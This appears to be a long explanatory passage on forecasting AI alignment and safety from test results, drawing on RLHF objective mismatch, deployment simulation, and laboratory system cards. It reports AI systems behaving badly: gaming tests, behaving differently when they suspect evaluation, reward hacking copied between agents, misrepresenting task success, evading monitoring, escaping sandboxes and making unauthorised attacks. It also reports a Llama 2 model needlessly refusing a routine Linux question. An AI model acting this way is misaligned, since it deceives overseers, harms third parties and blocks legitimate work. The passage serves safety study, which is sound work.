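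Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this assumption on two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. They trained 1,000 dynamics models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, then compared each model's predictive accuracy with the reward a planner earned using it. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but accuracy across the full range of possible situations showed no clear relationship with reward. A good controller visits only a few of those situations, so accuracy in the rest has little effect on the reward it earns.

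They also showed that a model can become much worse for control without becoming less accurate. Starting from a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176, they searched for small changes to its last layer, which held about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making its predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy measure rose slightly. This proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them, because they searched for this one deliberately.

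Giving more weight to errors near the best path improved control when data was scarce, but this required knowing the best path in advance, which is rarely possible. By 2023, researchers had proposed enough solutions for *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) to sort them into categories, but it still described the best way to learn a dynamics model as unresolved. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) treats the mismatch as often acceptable for a single fixed task but critical when the environment changes.

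Lambert and Calandra applied the idea to RLHF in *The Alignment Ceiling*. They describe three links that can fail: between the reward model and the policy, between the reward model and the final tests, and between the policy and those tests. One of their examples is a Llama 2 model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop a program.

They argue that the problem is harder in RLHF than in control because a control task has a true reward to check against, whereas a reward model learns from a fixed set of preferences that may not match those of the eventual users. Their position paper measures none of the three links. The later correlations between reward-model accuracy and the performance of trained policies supply some of the missing evidence for the first link.

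### What separates the successes from the failures

The table sorts the main cases by features that might explain the results.

| Case | Use of the score | Does it measure the outcome itself? | Is the test data like the data that matters? | Did the outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | Choosing systems | Yes | Yes | Yes, with lower accuracy |
| Kaggle | Choosing systems | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
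| BLEU, phrase-based to neural | Reporting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Booking.com | Choosing systems | Often no | Partly | No visible relationship |
| Single neural translation metrics | Choosing outputs | No | Partly | Once, but not with a stronger model |
| BLEU in reinforcement learning | Training | No | Yes | No |
| ROUGE alone | Training | No | Partly | No, it got worse |

The ImageNet score measures the outcome directly, because the researchers wanted models to label images correctly. The answer key is also fixed, so a model can't exploit it the way a policy can exploit a learned evaluator.

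The ImageNet and ROUGE cases differ in the other columns as well as in whether the score was used for training, so comparing them does not establish that training on the score causes the failures. The Google experiment best isolates the effect of training on the score, because the metric, language pair and rating method stayed the same. Booking.com shows that a score can fail even when no one trains directly on it. ROUGE combined with imitation shows that training on a poor score can still help when something else constrains the model.

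An exact alignment check, such as whether an agent deleted a file it was told to keep, has more in common with ImageNet than with ROUGE, so ROUGE's record is a poor reason to distrust it. ImageNet's record is also a poor reason to trust an AI judge of honesty that supplies the training reward, because such a judge belongs with the metrics that failed.

### How far a few cases can support a base rate

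Only three of these results compare a model before and after training on a score: BLEU in reinforcement learning, ROUGE alone, and ROUGE with imitation. In two of the three, the human ratings did not improve. If we treat every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, the estimated failure rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 93%. Even this interval is too narrow, because two of the cases come from the same paper.

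There is also a selection problem, since a metric that fails makes a better story than one that works. Suppose that 30% of metrics fail and that a failure is five times as likely as a success to become a well-known case. The share of failures among well-known cases is then

$$\frac{0.3 \times 5}{0.3 \times 5 + 0.7} \approx 68\%.$$

A forecaster who counted famous examples would more than double the true rate.

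The Kaggle and Booking.com studies have less of this problem because each examined a whole series of results instead of picking one. Their findings point in opposite directions, so averaging them would be meaningless. It is better to use the study that more closely matches the case being forecast, and to give it less weight than any direct evidence from reward models.

The base rate also depends on what is being forecast. Shy-hunyuan-MT had one of the five highest human evaluation scores among AI systems in 13 of the 15 language pairs where the automatic ranking put it first. The ranking was good evidence that the system was strong, but not that it was the best. If a laboratory's new model comes first on the same kind of evaluator used to train it, it is much safer to forecast that the model is among the better ones than that it is the best aligned.

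## Carrying test results over to deployment

A model can improve on a safety test and get worse in use, because its rate of misbehaviour depends on the prompts as well as on the model. If a share $w_i$ of prompts are of type *i*, and the model misbehaves on a share $r_i$ of those, its overall rate is

$$\text{rate} = \sum_i w_i\, r_i.$$

Safety tests and real traffic contain very different proportions of adversarial and ordinary prompts. In an invented example, a new model resists adversarial prompts better than the old one but makes more mistakes on ordinary prompts.

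| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on adversarial prompts | 20% | 10% |
| Failure rate on ordinary prompts | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Result on a test with 90% adversarial prompts | 18.0% | 9.0% |
| Result in real use, with 1% adversarial prompts | 0.30% | 0.40% |

The failure rate halves on the test but rises by a third in use. Developers have a good reason to test on difficult prompts, since the old model fails only about once in a thousand ordinary ones. But nobody can calculate the failure rate in use from such a test without knowing how common each kind of prompt is in use.

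Failure rates can also change in deployment, because agents work with tools on long tasks, may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, and may copy other agents.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes its weights from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

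1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random. In each one, pick a user message and delete everything after it, including the model's reply.
2. Have the candidate model write a new reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Count the known kinds with an AI grader. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real traffic and compare.

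The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including hateful content and lying about a tool's results. The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

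The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but they did not exist when OpenAI decided to release the model.

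### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better and some much worse. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

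| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating invented facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The simulation underestimated how often this happened by a factor of 21, its largest error for GPT-5.4, but an audit of the simulated conversations would have caught the behaviour before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in this traffic.

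The team also tested whether the simulation could predict if a rate would go up or down. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a standard test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only disallowed content. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%.

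These percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, pooled over three releases. Three of the 13 changes concern extremism, where no model had failed any of the challenging prompts, so those prompts produced ties, which the team counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and the challenging prompts on 7 of 10. A forecaster also doesn't know beforehand which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. The simulation still looks better, but by a smaller margin than 92% to 54%.

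The simulation had a smaller advantage over a simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate for GPT-5.4 would be the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall on the score the team had chosen in advance. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a forecaster sees only the predicted change. In the categories where the simulation predicted a change of at least that size from GPT-5.2's real rate, the published figures show that it was more accurate only about half the time.

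Part of the problem is bias in the simulation, which a developer can partly correct by comparing simulated rates with each other instead of with real ones. For harassment, the simulated rate barely changed, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 56.0 to 63.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate would have wrongly suggested a large fall. But comparing simulated rates would not have improved every forecast.

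To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Neither the model nor the mix of prompts had changed, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed.

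Deployment rates also change when the model stays the same. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of this. A forecast should therefore specify the weeks it covers.

A forecast can match the outcome even when the grader is wrong. The same AI grader produces both numbers, so if it misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast still looks accurate. For several categories, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to reveal what the model intended.

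### Rare failures

In these experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, because of the size of the sample. If a failure has probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So even after a million replies with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 1 in 333,000. At that rate, a product that writes a billion replies a week would have about 3,000 failures a week.

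Simulated testing can miss severe harms that are rare. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose risky conversations are 1% of traffic, and a developer simulates 500,000 of them and finds 10 failures. The failure rate is 1 in 50,000 among risky conversations, so these failures add 1 in 5 million to the overall rate. This works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky. It also can't reveal a failure that depends on a new feature, because no old conversation includes that feature. Developers still need adversarial tests for those cases, even though such tests provide little information about how often the failures would occur.

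### Forecasting without private data

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, the WildChat results were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

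The average hides large differences between categories. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) separated out six categories that mostly concern work with tools or longer tasks, such as lying about tools. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as an outside auditor would usually have to, had a smaller effect, raising the average error on misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

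Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several laboratories. The ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97 across 11 models. This is surprising, since Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios and WildChat consists largely of short, ordinary chats. They offer two explanations. The WildChat ranking may reflect a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults. If the second is right, the agreement between the rankings is poor evidence about dangerous behaviour.

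### Tools and long tasks

A small failure rate per step can become a large one over a long task. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving at each step, and the steps are independent, it will misbehave at least once in about 1% of 10-step tests and 39% of 500-step tasks. Real steps aren't independent, so the exact figures will differ, but the failure rate on a short test can't be used as the failure rate on a long task.

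OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model built for long-running work after several incidents. It turned the failures into new tests and found that progress on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This result directly supports training against an evaluator, provided the evaluator's tasks resemble those in deployment in length and mix.

Deployment Simulation is harder when the model uses tools. An agent's next action may depend on files, websites and earlier errors that no longer exist, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the company's coding agent, Codex.

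The team then asked a judge model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the time of that session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

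Simulating GPT-5.4 in this way gave misbehaviour rates close to its real ones. The team also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper has no later measurements to test this. The evidence that the method can predict a new agent's behaviour is therefore weaker than the evidence for chat.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% involved severe misrepresentation of success, and around 2% involved severe evasion of monitoring. At 2% per session, someone who runs 50 sessions has a 64% chance of at least one severe case. GPT-5.4 misrepresented whether it had finished its work in only 0.26% of ChatGPT replies, but a session contains many replies, so forecasters need to specify whether a rate is per reply or per session.

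### Automated passes and expert review

An automated check can also pass work that an expert would reject. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives agents real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on their solutions. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 solutions written by AI agents from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

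Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so they also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Even after an adjustment for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem.

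The gap also seemed to be growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. So there is good evidence that the automated score was too high, but little evidence about whether it also exaggerated the rate of progress. The agents could not revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, so the comparison may understate how useful they are.

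Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that these tests were often written to check one particular change, so they may fail a different solution that is equally good. This seems to have been uncommon in the sample the maintainers reviewed, where they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems. For a forecast about agents, expert review of even a few dozen passes and failures would show whether the automated score is too high or too low.

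### Models that recognise tests

Most tests do not resemble real use, and models can distinguish the two. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. They also checked its reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test and for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

| Source of the record | Classified as a test | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
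|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model could recognise nearly every test when asked, but while working it often did not mention that it was being tested. A developer who counts only mentions will therefore underestimate evaluation awareness.

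Newer models recognize evaluations more often but disclose it less often. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

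Test awareness matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such effects in the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction, so readers can't correct the audit results for the effect.

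A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only cut the rate from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and this comparison covers one environment.

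To see what this could do to a trend, suppose that a model cheats 34% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 7% of the time when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is

$$0.8 \times 7\% + 0.2 \times 34\% = 12.4\%.$$

If the next version recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, its measured cheating rate falls to 8.4%. The developer would report that cheating fell by a third, although users would still see a rate of 34%.

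The bias can also make models look less safe. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar production situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The true purpose and a false one moved the results strongly in opposite directions. This may also help explain the result with Fable 5.2, since the added line described the benchmark as measuring behaviour. A forecaster should therefore check how the model interpreted the test's purpose, and can't assume that the true rate is always higher than the measured one.

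Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in replications that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Good behaviour in that situation deserves less weight, because the model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking.

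### Agents that copy other agents

Developers usually test an agent alone, but many deployed agents read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter. Its 17 experiments used coding problems with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents were told not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

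Some agents also saw a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. These results are for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task, and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
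| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Copying doesn't explain all of the difference between 7% and 94%, because in the second row the sentence about acceptance raised cheating even when no teammate had cheated. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

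Rejecting the cheats offered limited protection. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Those agents could still see in the record working code that passed the faulty test. A monitor can therefore catch nearly every violation and still fail to prevent later ones if other agents can see what it caught.

Warnings from honest teammates helped more when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% cheated if the record had marked it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, cheating reached 30% after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings.

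Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. The difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

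Other models reacted differently. One accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in another setting, where an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A forecaster therefore can't apply one correction to every model. All the problems were coding tasks with a faulty test, and most experiments started from a planted cheat, so the results don't show how often a first cheat appears and gains acceptance in real teams.

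How often agents see an accepted cheat strongly affects a forecast. Suppose an agent cheats 7% of the time alone and 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. If one agent in ten sees such a cheat, the overall rate is 15.7%, more than double the rate found by testing agents alone. A developer can measure the two rates by running the agent with an honest record and with one that contains an accepted cheat, but the share of agents that see a cheat accepted depends on how often the deployed evaluator accepts bad work.

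## Judging a laboratory's claim that a model is better aligned

Outsiders can rarely measure how a new model behaves in real use, so they usually rely on its system card, in which the developer describes its own tests, and sometimes on a separate risk report. Anthropic's documents from 2026 are useful for practising such judgements, because readers can compare what each one implied with what happened soon afterward.

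In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described the model as the company's best-aligned "by essentially all available measures". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, said the model also probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any the company has released. Readers can use six questions to work out what a claim of better alignment implies.

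| Question | Why it matters | Answer for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Which measure improved? | Models can improve on one measure and get worse on another | Nearly all of Anthropic's own, but early versions did worse than Opus 4.6 in two outside tests |
| Which model is the comparison? | A weak predecessor makes any successor look good | Anthropic's earlier releases |
| Did the developer hold the measure out? | Training on a test makes its score less informative | Anthropic did not train on its audits or monitors, but their findings influenced training |
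| Did the evaluator change too? | The score may change although the model has not | Yes, Anthropic had improved its audits and monitoring |
| How aware was the model of being tested? | It may behave differently elsewhere | Suppressing signs of awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour |
| How much more do people use the model? | More use creates more opportunities for failure | Staff used it more widely and supervised it less |

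On the third question, Anthropic says it treats audits and monitoring as an outer test. If they reveal a problem, staff build a simple test that recreates it and try fixes on that test. The training data for the fix comes from a third set of situations. This is a sensible design, but an error weakened it. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the program that calculated rewards could see the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's monitors read that reasoning, and the company says the error may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets in it. The same error affected Opus 4.6, so it doesn't clearly favour either model in the comparison.

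### How a better-aligned model can carry more risk

Anthropic explains its two claims by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A skilled guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because clients hire skilled guides for harder climbs. The calculation behind this is

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{tasks} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{share not stopped} \times \text{harm per failure}.$$

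Suppose the failure rate falls fivefold while autonomous use rises tenfold:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous tasks | 1 million | 10 million |
| Serious failures per million tasks | 10 | 2 |
| Expected serious failures | 10 | 20 |

The new model is a fifth as likely to fail on each task, but it does ten times as many tasks, so expected failures rise from 10 to 20. Better monitoring could reverse this increase. If it stops 80% of the new model's failures, 4 get through, compared with 5 for the old model, where monitoring stopped half. But a more capable model may also do more damage when it fails. If each failure does three times as much harm, the expected harm is 2.4 times as high as before, even with the better monitoring.

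Anthropic says it came to use Mythos Preview broadly, often with more access and less human involvement, because the model had proved so reliable. A forecaster who predicts a lower failure rate should therefore usually predict more autonomous use too.

Even very low rates can matter at this scale. Anthropic found through monitoring that the model was dishonest about its own rule-breaking, or tried to make it harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (2 in a million). At a rate of 0.0002%, 100 million completions would include 200 cases.

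The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects to the comparison with a guide, because climbers choose to take the risk. It compares the public to passengers on an aircraft with AI as its engine. The objection changes which result matters, though not the arithmetic. Someone deciding whether to give the model a task needs the risk per task, while a regulator protecting people who never chose to use it needs the total risk.

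### June: slightly weaker scores and a wider release

A forecaster who extrapolated from the April claim would have predicted that the next model would be even better aligned. A more cautious forecaster would have predicted a similar or slightly worse result, since a record score is often partly due to luck.

Anthropic, which then rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", had also said it would probably give a higher rating to a much more capable model with similar tendencies. It originally added that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low, but later revised the statement to limit that optimism to the kinds of failure already found in Mythos Preview.

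Mythos 5 came out in June. Anthropic found it slightly weaker than Mythos Preview on alignment, about level with Opus 4.8, and ahead of its other earlier models. It scored 161.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview, and the margins of error overlapped. The model was not much more capable, so Anthropic's rule predicted, correctly, that the rating would stay the same.

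"Slightly weaker" summarises many tests with conflicting results. The table shows some of the June card's results on misuse and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses malicious computer tasks (higher is better) | 93.8% | 81.7% | 85.7% |
| Injection succeeds within 100 attempts, outside benchmark | 6.1% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
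| Injection succeeds in a web browser, no safeguards | 5.9% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| The same, with the safeguards then in use | 2.0% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

Each of the three models ranks first on at least one test. Opus 4.8 is the worst in the browser without safeguards and the best with them, so the verdict also depends on whether the claim is about the model or the whole product. Updated safeguards cut the rate for Mythos 5 from 6.5% to zero without changing the model.

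Several other signs were unfavourable. Anthropic released a version of the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards, so it had to consider the new risks that the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. During training, Mythos 5 reasoned more than earlier models had about how it would be graded, and in tests it more often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Anthropic judged that this probably had not undermined its conclusions, partly because it had seen little new misbehaviour in internal use.

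A forecaster could reasonably have expected the rating to stay at "very low" in the next report, with perhaps a one in three chance of a rise. The forecast would also have needed precise wording, because the summary in an early version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section of the corrected card gives it as "very low". A question about whether the rating would rise to "low" could have been resolved either way, depending on which passage was used.

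### July and August: the incidents and the new rating

In July, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a UK AISI cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and that it was running without its cyber safeguards. In October, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

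The test doesn't measure how often the model fails for ordinary customers, who use it with safeguards. But the misconduct is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding. When UK AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the misconduct. The April update had already described a milder form of this tendency, in which Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions and ordinary norms to get around an obstacle. It was therefore foreseeable that another serious incident would happen, especially in a test with fewer restrictions, but not when.

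Anthropic had separately disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A faulty setup in an outside company's test environment had connected the models to the internet. According to a follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

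In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says models had this unintended access 141,006 times, so there was about one incident per 47,000 opportunities. At that rate, an audit of 3,000 sessions would have a 6% chance of including at least one incident. The delay also weakens Anthropic's argument that it would notice serious misbehaviour. But the argument in the April update was about internal use, and these incidents happened in outside test environments, so they don't refute it directly.

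In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the report's separate claims still implied a very low risk, but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

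Greater uncertainty can raise a risk estimate without any change in the model. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if a safety assessment is right and 5% if it is wrong. With a 10% chance that the assessment is wrong, the overall risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%.$$

If the chance that the assessment is wrong rises to 20%, the risk becomes 1.08%. The change from "very low" to "low" is therefore poor evidence that the models had become less aligned and better evidence that Anthropic had trusted its earlier assessment too much.

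The August report also described an internal model, Model 2, which Anthropic considered somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and did not plan to release. A company's latest system card may therefore not cover its most capable model. Forecasts of a laboratory's overall risk should include unreleased internal models, even though outsiders have little evidence about how the laboratory uses them.

A forecaster in August should have expected the next rating to be "low" again, even if test scores improved. A few months of good scores would not resolve the doubts that the incidents had raised about the assessment itself.

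### November: better sandbox results and more suspicion

Anthropic again rated the risk as low when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports results from a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
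|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2's rate was lower than Mythos 5's by a factor of 12.6, but about the same as Opus 5.5's. The first comparison is the right one for a customer replacing Mythos 5, and the second is better for judging whether Anthropic's methods had recently improved. As in the earlier arithmetic, the expected number of violations would still rise if people gave Mythos 5.2 more than 12.6 times as many tasks of this kind as Mythos 5.

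Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real behaviour harder to predict. In a UK AISI test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the same were true of the sandbox test, only 4% of the scenarios would show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. All the violations could have come from those scenarios, in which case its rate there would be

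$$\frac{3.1\%}{0.04} \approx 78\%.$$

There is no evidence that the true figure is anywhere near this high, and suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour. But if the model had been suspicious in only half the scenarios, the highest possible rate would have been 6.2%. The more often a model suspects a test, the less we can learn from a good result about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

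In November, a sensible forecast for the next model would have been low single-digit rates on the same sandbox test and a much wider range for real use. Newer Claude models misbehaved less in the UK AISI scenario, which is some reason for optimism, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

### When the evaluator decides what ships

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

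In this case, the evaluator helped users by stopping a worse policy from reaching them, although it didn't improve any policy. This resembles best-of-n sampling, except that the selection is among whole models instead of responses. Suppose half of a laboratory's candidate models fail seriously on 1 task in 10,000, the other half fail seriously on 4 in 10,000, and the laboratory uses a test to decide whether to approve each candidate.

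| Test | Good candidates that pass | Bad candidates that pass | Average failures per 10,000 tasks among released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Ordinary test | 90% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Better test | 90% | 5% | 1.2 |

A better evaluator directly improves the released models here, and the reward variance and training errors discussed earlier don't matter. But the developer must be willing to reject a model. If the developer instead keeps making small changes and retesting, a bad model with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The developer can reduce this problem by using new tests for each attempt.

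The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests can stop a release, even though stopping one is costly for the company. It is weaker evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is well aligned. To judge that, a forecaster would need to know what OpenAI changed after the first model failed and whether the second model faced new tests. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, so a forecast of its release dates should allow for more such delays.

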